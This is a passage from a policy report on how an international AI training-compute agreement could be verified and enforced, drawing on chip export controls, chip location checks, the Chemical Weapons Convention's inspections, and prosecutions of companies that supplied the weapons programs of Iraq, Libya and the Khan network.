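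The government can also decide which sales to allow, instead of leaving that to the vendor. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The vendor no longer has to guess whether a Malaysian buyer is honest, but an understaffed agency has to examine each application. Washington has also allowed some of the trade it used to prosecute. Since January 2026 it has considered applications for licences to sell China the H200, one of the chips that Hsu admitted smuggling. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips. Legal sales reduce the profit from smuggling, but an AI agreement could not allow sales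 to a developer that wanted to exceed the limit.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

Chinese developers may not need to smuggle chips, because American controls cover the movement of chips and, as Epoch AI notes, Chinese customers can generally rent computing power abroad unless they are on a sanctions list or pursuing a forbidden use such as weapons development. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia said it was checking the reports. Senator Scott raised similar reports about Singapore and Thailand at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

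Renting chips would also be a cheap way to break an AI agreement. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 rented H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit in 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $1.4 million.

Cloud providers have little duty to check who their customers are or what they are training. They must screen customers against sanctions lists, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned them that they may need a licence if they know a customer will train a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2024 the department had proposed a stronger rule, which would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with dangerous cyber capabilities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a know-your-customer scheme of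 this kind, the US government cannot learn how China gets around existing controls.

An AI agreement could require less of a provider than American export law does. The provider would have to know who each customer was and count how many chips it used and for how long, which it already does for billing, but would not have to judge whether the customer served the Chinese army. A customer might spread a training run over several providers so that none saw the total. Splitting a run this way is technically harder than using one cluster, and providers could prevent it by reporting large rentals to a common register. The register would hold commercially sensitive information about every large AI developer, so companies and governments would want strict limits on who could read it.

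### Tracking chips and controlling remote access

Two bills in Congress would extend the duties of vendors and cloud providers. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification and would make vendors report signs of diversion. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for using controlled chips over the internet. Neither appears to have become law.

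One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in China. A slow reply proves little, since the network might be congested, and the method cannot locate a chip that never connects. But if thousands of chips failed to reply, an inspector would know where to go first, and replicas could not pass the test because they would lack the secret key.

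Huang said that Nvidia has already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. The tool is voluntary, so its use is limited when a customer can decline to install it. An AI agreement could make a location check a condition of sale, with vendors refusing further chips and repairs to any buyer whose chips stopped responding to the check. This would raise the chance of detecting smuggling without requiring many more inspectors.

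Location checks would not stop people from renting computing power remotely, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be. Requiring licences for remote access would address this, but only for providers within reach of American law. A Malaysian data centre that runs on Nvidia chips is within reach as long as it needs more of them. One that ran on Chinese chips would answer to Malaysia and China, so the United States would have to persuade those governments to act.

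## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspected companies and cheating states

American export controls reach only the companies that need American goods. A treaty can reach the others by making every government responsible for the companies on its territory, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has done since 1997. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private plants to check that they make nothing forbidden. Its inspectors had made 4,891 such visits by August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). No routine visit appears to have caught a company making weapons. Over the same years, investigators found that Syria, a member state, had used chemical weapons repeatedly,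 and several Western governments accused Russia, also a member, of using them for assassination.

### How the inspections reach private plants

Each member state must make the ban part of its criminal law and apply it to everyone on its territory and to its citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and forwards them to the OPCW. About 350 British organisations report each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. But of the 24 countries covered by United Nations talks on a Middle East free of such weapons, only 14 have comprehensive laws to carry out the Convention, and five have none, including two that never joined it.

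What a plant must declare depends on the chemicals it handles. The Convention sorts the dangerous ones into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but are not made in large commercial quantities, while Schedule 3 chemicals are made in such quantities. Ordinary chemical plants that handle nothing on the lists but might be able to switch to making weapons form a fourth group.

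The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 sites regularly and chooses Schedule 2 sites partly by risk. It picks Schedule 3 sites and ordinary plants largely at random, and a site already inspected under one category is less likely to be chosen under another. The table uses 2024 figures from OPCW (2025).

| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Chance of inspection in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
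| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

At this rate, an average plant would be inspected once every 25 years. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, and its members have budgeted to return to that number in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. That would raise the average yearly chance of inspection to only 4.8 percent.

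Schedule 3 sites and ordinary plants are less likely to be inspected in countries with large chemical industries. The Convention limits the combined yearly inspections of such sites in any one country to 20, or to three plus 5 percent of their number if that is lower. In a country with 1,000 of them, at most 2 percent can be inspected each year. They also get five days' notice of an inspection.

### What the inspectors have found

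The 200 inspections in 2024 recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about whether a site is complying. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention. The problems inspectors found were mostly in the paperwork. In 108 inspections they recommended adding information to the declaration, and three inspections were of plants that were on the list only because of mistakes in their declarations.

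The trade records are less reliable. When one member ships a scheduled chemical to another, both should report it. In 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare (70 percent) showed discrepancies. Most of these discrepancies probably have innocent causes, such as a shipment leaving in one year and arriving in the next. But a diverted shipment would be hard to notice among hundreds of innocent discrepancies.

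### American penalties

The United States has separate penalties for making a weapon and for obstructing inspectors. Under its 1998 implementing act, anyone who knowingly makes or acquires a chemical weapon can be imprisoned for any number of years, or sentenced to life imprisonment or death if somebody dies. When the act passed, the civil fine was up to $25,000 a day for refusing an inspection and up to $5,000 for failing to keep records. Both amounts have since risen with inflation. Knowingly committing either violation is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

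A guilty company would rather pay $25,000 a day than let inspectors find a weapon, so the act lets the government ask a court for a search warrant if the owner refuses entry. A law enforcing an AI agreement would need the same power, or a fine for refusal large enough to match the penalty for a hidden training run.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Convention, although it would bring foreign inspectors into their plants. Their trade association advised negotiators for years, and companies in several countries hosted trial inspections before the text was final. In 1997, when it looked as though the US Senate might not ratify the Convention, the association urged senators to approve it.

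Money was one reason. The Convention forbids members to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk. Reputation mattered too, especially after the press reported that Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons program in the 1980s. Companies could also protect their trade secrets by helping to write the inspection rules. For example, OPCW instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that checks a sample only against a list of relevant chemicals and doesn't reveal what else is in it.

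None of this cost the chemical industry much, because hardly any of its income came from weapons. Frontier developers are in a very different position, because an AI agreement would forbid the next version of their main product. A trade rule could still win some of them over. If members agreed to sell advanced chips only to other members, a developer whose government stayed out would lose its supply.

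### Does a clean record mean that companies comply?

Suppose a share f of plants is cheating and an inspector who visits a cheating plant detects it with probability d. If inspectors chose plants at random, the chance that all 200 visits would find nothing is (1 − fd)^200, which stays above 5 percent as long as fd is below about 1.5 percent. If inspectors always detected cheating, about 75 of the 5,072 plants could therefore be cheating and a year's inspections would still have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. If they detected it one time in ten, the number could be about 750.

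If all 4,891 visits since 1997 had been equally clean, the second figure would fall from 750 to about 31, though many of those were repeat visits to the same sites.

There are reasons to think that d is low. In 2024, inspectors took samples for chemical analysis in only six of the 200 inspections, and they took none in 2021 or 2022. Plants usually know when inspectors are coming. More importantly, routine inspections cover only declared sites, and a company that wanted to make a weapon could use an undeclared building.

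Most companies probably comply, but the evidence for this comes mainly from their incentives rather than from the inspections. A chemical company has little to gain from making weapons. It would have few possible buyers, its managers would risk life in prison, and its staff would have to handle chemicals that might kill them.

The small gain also explains how such sparse inspection could be enough. Suppose a plant has a 4 percent chance of a visit each year and inspectors would notice illegal production half the time, so the chance of detection is 2 percent. If detection cancels the gain, any further loss more than 49 times the gain would deter the plant's owner. For an illegal order worth $1 million, that is $49 million, which a medium-sized company could easily lose if it lost its licence and its customers.

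If the $500 billion developer in the earlier examples stood to gain $5 billion, deterring it would require a loss of $245 billion at the same detection probability, so dissolving the company would be enough. If the expected gain were $55 billion, as in the examples that include a possible decisive advantage, the loss would have to be $2.7 trillion, more than five times what the company is worth.

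### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 a nerve-agent attack in the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared air strikes. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all of it had been destroyed.

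President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept back some of its chemical weapons. OPCW experts began finding gaps in its declaration in 2014, and the government amended the declaration 20 times in response to their questions. The amendments added a production facility, four research sites and a substantial number of munitions. The experts raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024.

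The attacks were the other sign. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW repeatedly concluded that Syrian government forces had used nerve agent and chlorine, which Syria and Russia denied.

Other governments responded in several ways:

- Russia and China vetoed sanctions in the UN Security Council in February 2017. Later that year Russia also blocked the renewal of the joint investigation that had been assigning blame.
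- The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base in April 2017, after a nerve-agent attack. A year later it bombed three sites together with Britain and France.
- OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021. Newsday notes that no member had ever received this punishment before.

The suspension did Assad almost no harm. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that Syria lost its vote and its rights to stand for the OPCW's Executive Council and to hold office. Its delegates could still attend meetings and submit documents. The members had first given Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding, but it did none of what they asked.

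The air strikes may have done more. Investigators do not appear to have blamed Assad's forces for a large chemical attack after April 2018, but by then his side was winning the war and had less need of such weapons. The strikes did not make him give up the hidden stock.

Inspectors got proper access only when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new government amended Syria's declaration in June. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs.

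Members restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, so the members made an exception because of its progress. That seems sensible, since a government has little reason to keep cooperating if the penalty continues after it starts.

Even a willing government can lose evidence. In August 2025 former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. Inspectors had to wait until the area was safe, and when they arrived in January 2026 the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the authorities said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. They promised to investigate.

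### Poisonings blamed on Russia

Russia declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, and in 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it declared. Since then, Western governments have accused Russia of three poisonings, all of which it denies.

| Target | How the poison came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain (Salisbury, 2018) | A British military laboratory identified a nerve agent, and the OPCW confirmed it | More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials; American and European sanctions |
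| Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader (Siberia, 2020) | Doctors moved him to Berlin, where a German military laboratory found a nerve agent; the OPCW confirmed it | European and American sanctions on officials and research institutes |
| Navalny again (death in prison, 2024) | Five European governments analysed samples from his body and announced in February 2026 that a toxin had killed him | A joint accusation, sent to the OPCW |

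Detection was fast in the first two cases. Britain named the type of poison eight days after the attack on Skripal. Police traced the suspects through security cameras and travel records, and investigative journalists identified them as officers of Russian military intelligence. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded bottle of the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

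If the accusations are right, Russia attacked Navalny about two and a half years after Skripal, undeterred by the quick detection of the first attack or the response to it. Russia answered the expulsions of its diplomats by expelling a similar number of Western ones. The sanctions targeted particular officials, or restricted loans and exports that Russia could largely do without. If a government values frightening its opponents more than it minds such losses, even certain detection will not deter it.

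Russia eventually lost some standing. In 2023 it failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council, which has 41 members and no permanent seats, and OPCW (2026) lists it as an observer at the council's March 2026 session. It still has a vote in the annual conference of all members. The United States and China could not lose their seats this way under the MIRI draft, because they would be the only initial members of its council.

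The OPCW can usually identify the chemical used in an attack but not who used it. Syria is the only country where its members have given it the job of identifying culprits. The Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, and the OPCW has confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, but its staff cannot investigate who was responsible unless the members decide they should. Asked about alleged attacks in Sudan, the Director-General said the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

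### The inspection nobody has requested

The Convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating by states. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members).

The Convention's rule is the reverse of the MIRI draft's consensus rule, which would let the United States or China block an inspection alone. An accused power would need the votes of 31 other members to block an inspection under the Convention, and neither it nor its accuser may vote.

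Yet no member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, and none appears to have done so since. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect looks innocent. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. In the Skripal case, Britain had good evidence of who carried out the attack, but inspectors would have needed the address of a secret laboratory in Russia.

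The procedure is also slow. The OPCW gives 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and the accused state can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours, for a total of five days. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, and traces of a chemical may survive a hurried clean-up, but five days is ample time to erase a computer's records.

Powerful states have also made exceptions for themselves. The American act implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The Convention does not permit such a refusal. If the United States wrote the same exceptions into a law on data centres, China would surely copy them.

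### What carries over to data centres

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the Convention and four other security arrangements. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification and could attract members by sharing the benefits of AI, much as the OPCW helps its members use chemistry for peaceful purposes. The Convention's system of national laws, declarations and inspections would transfer fairly easily to companies that own data centres.

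Inspectors would have far fewer large data centres to cover than chemical plants. If an agreement covered 500 data centres, the OPCW's 200 inspections a year would give each a 40 percent chance of a visit, ten times that of an average chemical plant. But visits alone would usually miss short training runs. As calculated earlier, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit in 29 days. Even if inspectors came to each site twice a year at random times, the chance of a visit during those 29 days would be only about 15 percent. The agreement would have to rely mainly on instruments that record computing continuously, and inspectors would mostly check that nobody had tampered with them. Like the OPCW's blinded equipment, these instruments could report whether a run exceeded the limit without revealing what the developer was training.

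The Convention's record with states is less encouraging. Syria's violations became obvious because they left victims whom doctors could examine. A government that secretly trained a powerful model might leave no such evidence until it used the model, and by then it could be too late to respond. Inspectors could not search freely for Syria's hidden weapons until Assad fell, more than ten years after they first noticed that something was missing. Most of the issues they had raised were still unresolved in mid-2026.

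An AI agreement could allow inspections without a government having to make the first accusation. Certain measurements, such as unexplained power use or chips that stopped responding to location checks, could trigger an inspection automatically. The inspectorate could also make a fixed number of surprise visits to every major country each year, so that a visit would not imply an accusation. These measures would remove some of the diplomatic reasons for never requesting an inspection, but they would not ensure that cheating was punished quickly or severely. In Syria's case, members waited seven years to impose a punishment and then only took away its vote.

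## Prosecuting companies that supplied foreign weapons programs

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, Iraq and Libya bought much of what they needed for their chemical weapons programs from private companies in Europe and the United States. A few of those suppliers were prosecuted, as were some of the Europeans who worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer whose network sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Their cases suggest what might happen to a company that helped a foreign government break an AI agreement, for example by selling it chips or sending it engineers.

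### Six suppliers

Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, helped Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas, some of it allegedly bought from Alcolac, a chemical company in Baltimore. Matrix Churchill sold Iraq machine tools it had made in Britain. The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, and Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, supplied the nuclear program that Khan's network was building for Libya.

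| Supplier | Who discovered it | Period of supply | Legal action | Law used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imhausen-Chemie | Foreign intelligence services | From 1984 | Arrest in 1989 | Export and tax law | 5 years for the head; 10 to 16 months for three staff, one suspended |
| Frans van Anraat | US customs | 1986–88 | Dutch charges in 2005 | War crimes law | 16 years 6 months |
| Alcolac | US customs | 1987–88 | Guilty plea in 1989 | Export law | Company convicted on one count |
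| Matrix Churchill | British customs | Late 1980s | Trial in 1992 | Export law | Three executives acquitted |
| The Tinners | American intelligence | Late 1990s to 2003 | Charges in 2011 | War Material Act | 50 and 41 months for the sons; 2 years suspended for the father |
| Gotthard Lerch | American and German intelligence | 1999–2003 | In custody from 2004 | Export and weapons law | 5 years 6 months, about 2 years served |

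Van Anraat's sentence was three times as long as the next longest because Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes instead of illegal exports. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* records a sentence of 15 years at trial and 17 on appeal. The Supreme Court cut six months from the sentence because he had waited so long for trial, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). Italian police had arrested him at America's request years earlier, as JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* reports, but he escaped to Iraq and lived there until 2003.

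The others spent much less time in prison. The Tinner brothers had already served their sentences in pre-trial detention, so they left the court free. Two of Lerch's associates in South Africa received sentences of up to 18 years, but the court suspended the sentences and the men served mostly house arrest, according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*.

### A tip in 1985, an arrest in 1989

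West Germany heard about the Libyan plant early. According to the federal government's report to parliament (Bundesregierung 1989), Imhausen signed its contract with a Hong Kong company in November 1984. Eight months later, the West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that named Imhausen, described the contract and suggested that the real customer was Libya. The government's licensing office checked the tip and found that Imhausen had not applied for any export licences, which did not rule out illegal exports. The foreign intelligence service had no information of its own and thought the technical clue in the tip proved nothing.

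In May 1988 the American embassy named Imhausen again. The finance ministry decided not to audit the company because the Americans had not said which goods it had shipped. In November the director of the CIA briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl in person. Auditors went to Imhausen in January 1989, after officials learned that the press was about to publish the story. The auditors found no illegal exports. The company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, denied involvement when police arrested him that May. He pleaded guilty 13 months later, according to JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*.

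If an AI agreement had a 12-month response window, a tip like the one in 1985 would arrive in time, but prosecutors did not open a formal investigation until January 1989, more than three years after such a window would have closed. Better detection would not have helped much, because the authorities already had the company's name and did not act on it.

### How many of Iraq's suppliers faced charges

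There seems to be no official count of the companies that supplied Iraq's weapons programs and later faced prosecution. In late 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a 12,000-page dossier on its programs. The dossier reportedly named more than 80 German companies that had contributed since the mid-1970s, according to DW's *Germans Accused of Aiding Iraqi Military*. German criminal law punishes people, not companies, so the best available measure is the number of companies whose staff or associates faced charges.

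Public records and press reports show at least eight:

- In March 1991 prosecutors in Darmstadt indicted 11 businessmen from three companies, Karl Kolb, its subsidiary Pilot Plant, and WET. The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe Confirms German Role in Iraq's Chemical Weapons Buildup* put their alleged exports at about $18 million and reported that investigators had information from more than 300 witnesses.
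- A fourth company, Ludwig Hammer, told Jungle World that the court in the Darmstadt poison-gas trial had acquitted it.
- Courts convicted officials of H+H, which had helped Iraq's missile and nuclear programs, and two men from another company that supplied its rockets.
- Prosecutors in Augsburg and Mannheim charged people linked to two more companies.

If all eight companies were in the dossier, about 10 percent of the German companies it named faced charges. At least two of the eight had staff convicted and at least one was acquitted, so between 2.5 and 9 percent of the named companies had convictions. This count may omit some prosecutions. Many of the companies in the dossier had probably sold legal goods, so the risk was higher for those that knowingly broke the law.

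These odds would have deterred few people. Hippenstiel-Imhausen made a $12 million profit on a $150 million contract, according to TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death*. If a supplier could keep a $12 million profit and was certain to be discovered, but had only a 2.5 percent chance of conviction, a conviction would have to cost it more than $480 million to outweigh the profit. At a 9 percent chance, the figure would be about $133 million.

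Khan's associates did not face much greater risks. Albright and Rietz estimate that his network involved more than 50 key people and name six who were convicted, about 12 percent.

### Why convictions were rare

Much of the help was legal at the time. Until August 1984, West Germany required export licences only for equipment specially designed to make chemical weapons. It then extended the requirement to any plant suitable for making them. But even in January 1989, a German could lawfully sell Libya the know-how for such a plant, or go there and help build it. Prosecutors also had to prove that an illegal export had damaged the country's security, its foreign relations or peace between nations. Prosecutors enforcing an AI agreement would face the same gap in the law if it controlled chips but let engineers sell their expertise or work on prohibited projects abroad.

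Most of the goods also had civilian uses. Kohl told his security council that some civilian chemical products were hard to tell apart from substances for weapons. The company Ludwig Hammer said it had installed heating and cooling in Iraqi schools and a university hospital. West German companies sent about 15 million consignments abroad each year, so officials could not search them all, and customs carried out only about 1,000 export audits.

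Even when the goods had clearly gone into a weapons program, prosecutors had to prove what the seller knew. They proved it in Van Anraat's case partly because he remained Iraq's only supplier of the chemical after a gas attack killed 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the judge rejected the argument that the attacks would have happened without him. The trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he shared the intention to destroy a people.

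Accounts differ on whether Lerch knew he was helping a nuclear weapons program. The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes* reports that he supplied Libya despite knowing that it wanted nuclear weapons, while the Arms Control Association says that Germany could not substantiate that he was knowingly involved in the program.

Evidence was often in another country or in a form that courts could not use. West Germany's intelligence service said that using its information on Imhausen in court would expose its sources. Hong Kong would allow an investigation of Imhausen's partner company there only if it received a formal request and the company agreed to cooperate. Belgian police seized a shipping agent's records but at first refused to let German customs officers read them. An informant provided boxes of papers from another company involved in the project, but the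 papers were mixed with rubbish from an office move. Imhausen's staff had reportedly taken documents abroad in spring 1988, after a newspaper story about Libya's chemical weapons.

Delay makes these problems worse. In *Deutsche Zulieferungen an die Chemiewaffenprogramme in Irak und Syrien* (2015), the German government explained that it could not trace most of the German goods Syria had used in its chemical weapons program because its licensing office normally destroyed applications after ten years, and most of the deliveries dated from 1982 to 1993. Investigators found no evidence that any German supplier had intentionally broken the law.

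Prosecuting suppliers would be easier in some ways with AI chips, because each chip has a serial number and vendors could keep electronic sales records indefinitely. But a government that suspected a foreign reseller would still need another country's help to search the reseller's offices.

### Matrix Churchill and the ministers who encouraged it

British guidelines barred exports of defence equipment that would significantly strengthen Iraq's ability to prolong its war with Iran. After the 1988 ceasefire, ministers relaxed the policy without telling Parliament, as The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers* describes. Matrix Churchill was among the companies that stood to benefit.

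Customs officers discovered that the company had sold Iraq machine tools that could make military equipment, and prosecutors charged three of its executives with breaking export controls. The executives said that the government had known about the exports and that they had been giving information to the intelligence services. Ministers signed certificates to keep sensitive documents out of the trial, according to Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report*, a textbook summary of the official inquiry that followed. The defence lawyers obtained the documents anyway. According to Statewatch's *UK*, the documents showed that government agencies had known of, approved and encouraged the sales.

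The trial collapsed in November 1992, and two of the executives received compensation in 2001. The inquiry, led by the judge Sir Richard Scott, cleared ministers of conspiring to send innocent men to prison but criticised many of their decisions. The case could fail without a conspiracy because one part of the government had prosecuted exports that another part wanted. Customs officers had warned trade officials about this possible defence in October 1990.

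A government that privately encouraged a frontier developer to exceed a training limit would have the same problem if it later prosecuted the developer under foreign pressure. The developer could ask the court for the official papers, and ministers would then have to reveal their own part in the violation or let the case fail.

### The Tinner files

The Tinners admitted helping Libya's nuclear weapons program from the late 1990s until June 2003. That month they signed a contract with a front company for the CIA, which paid them $1 million to help expose Khan's network. Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2004, but American officials pressed Switzerland not to charge the family.

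In 2007 the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners' work for the CIA. That November it ordered the destruction of evidence seized in the case. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, put the loss at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The government had some reason for concern, because the files included a design for an advanced nuclear weapon (Crail, *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*), but that would not justify destroying most of the evidence. Albright and Rietz say the government hoped the prosecution would collapse.

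Investigators found copies of some files in other archives and charged the three men in December 2011. By then prosecutors had run out of time to pursue some of the other offences, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). The judges thought the sentences in the plea deal were too light, but accepted the deal because a full trial might have failed. They had evidence that the family had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Khan's network, but could not establish whether any of it remained hidden.

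Governments may have good reasons to protect an informant, and the Tinners did help to close the network. But the judges concluded that the family had cooperated mainly for money and to escape punishment. A company that helped a state break an AI agreement could similarly become an informant when it expected to be caught, and a government that valued its information might protect it from prosecution. That protection would weaken the penalty but could increase the chance of discovering the state's program.

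### Tougher laws after Rabta

The Imhausen affair embarrassed West Germany abroad and forced it to change its export law quickly. Kohl and his foreign minister had initially rejected the American accusations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. In February 1989 the government proposed several changes, and parliament later tightened the law along these lines.

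| | Law in early 1989 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to make chemical weapons abroad | Generally legal | 2 to 15 years in prison |
| Exporting know-how for a suitable chemical plant | Licence needed only for the Eastern bloc | Licence needed for most countries |
| Illegal export | Up to 3 years, with proof of actual harm | Up to 5 years, with proof of a danger |
| Maximum administrative fine | 500,000 marks | 1 million marks |

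The government also planned to hire more investigators and let customs and the licensing office share data. Other countries tightened their rules too. Western governments had been coordinating their controls on chemicals since 1985 through the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries. In 1991 the United States extended its controls to Americans who helped foreign weapons programs. The first prosecution under those rules for acts outside the United States ended in a guilty plea over rocket fuel sent to Iraq, according to Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*.

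Changing what courts confiscate may matter as much as lengthening prison terms. The 1989 proposals noted that German authorities could take a violator's net profit, but left open whether they should be able to take the whole proceeds. A violator that loses the whole proceeds also loses what it spent on the goods, so even without a fine, its deterrence threshold falls from 100 percent to its profit margin. For Imhausen, that would have been 12/150, or 8 percent.

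German courts now confiscate the full proceeds of illegal exports, not only the profit. In July 2024 a Stuttgart court sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months in prison for sending electronic components to Russian companies linked to military production. It also confiscated about €880,000, the proceeds of the sales, according to ABC News' *A German court convicts a businessman of delivering components with military use*. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to a vendor that knowingly supplied a forbidden project. A vendor with a 30 percent profit margin would then expect to lose money on the sale if its chance of being caught were above 30 percent, even before counting any fine or prison sentence.

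### Did the new laws reduce supply?

Syria's records provide some evidence that prosecutions deterred German companies. The vast majority of German deliveries to its chemical weapons program took place before 1994, and Syria reported only one relevant delivery from 2000 onwards. It described that delivery too vaguely for officials to tell whether the goods had needed a licence. But Syria may also have needed fewer imports once it had built its plants, or may have found suppliers elsewhere. The figures also come from Assad's government, which hid other parts of the program.

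Other suppliers carried on. Between 1990 and 1993, three men obtained German control systems through a chain of companies and sent them to Libya, apparently for a second poison-gas plant. Two went to prison in 1997. The third fled to Lebanon, returned in 2006 and received a two-year suspended sentence, according to DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008). The Tinners and Lerch began supplying Libya's nuclear program after these shipments.

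The reforms seem to have made suppliers easier to convict, but the evidence that they deterred suppliers is weaker. Mail & Guardian reports that a court jailed a man named Berger for helping to install Indian equipment at a Libyan chemical weapons plant in 1994. Helping to build such a plant abroad would not have been a crime under the German law of early 1989. The case also shows how a buyer could replace European equipment with goods from a country outside the Australia Group.

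### The states that bought the goods

None of these prosecutions punished Iraq, Libya or Pakistan. In January 1989 the West German ambassador asked Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to allow an international inspection of the Rabta plant. Libya replied the next day that it would accept only controls that applied equally to every country. An unexplained fire damaged the plant in March 1990, and Gaddafi accused the United States and Germany of sabotage. Libya gave up its nuclear program in late 2003 under international pressure, before German or Swiss courts had convicted anyone of supplying it. Pakistan pardoned Khan and kept him under house arrest for several years.

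Stopping suppliers can still delay a state that depends on them. In January 1989, German and American officials meeting in Washington agreed that Libya could not repair the damaged equipment at Rabta or finish the plant without outside help. An AI program that relied on imported chips and foreign engineers would be vulnerable in the same way. The United States could do most of the work with its own companies, and China increasingly could too, so prosecuting foreign suppliers would do much less to stop either country.

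## Banned CFC-11 in China: companies breaking a treaty their government had signed

In the 2010s, small factories in China broke a treaty by making or using CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. They did so for their own profit and against their national government's declared policy, whereas the companies that supplied Libya and Iraq were helping foreign governments. Scientists noticed the violation from measurements taken outside China, but only the Chinese authorities could close the factories.

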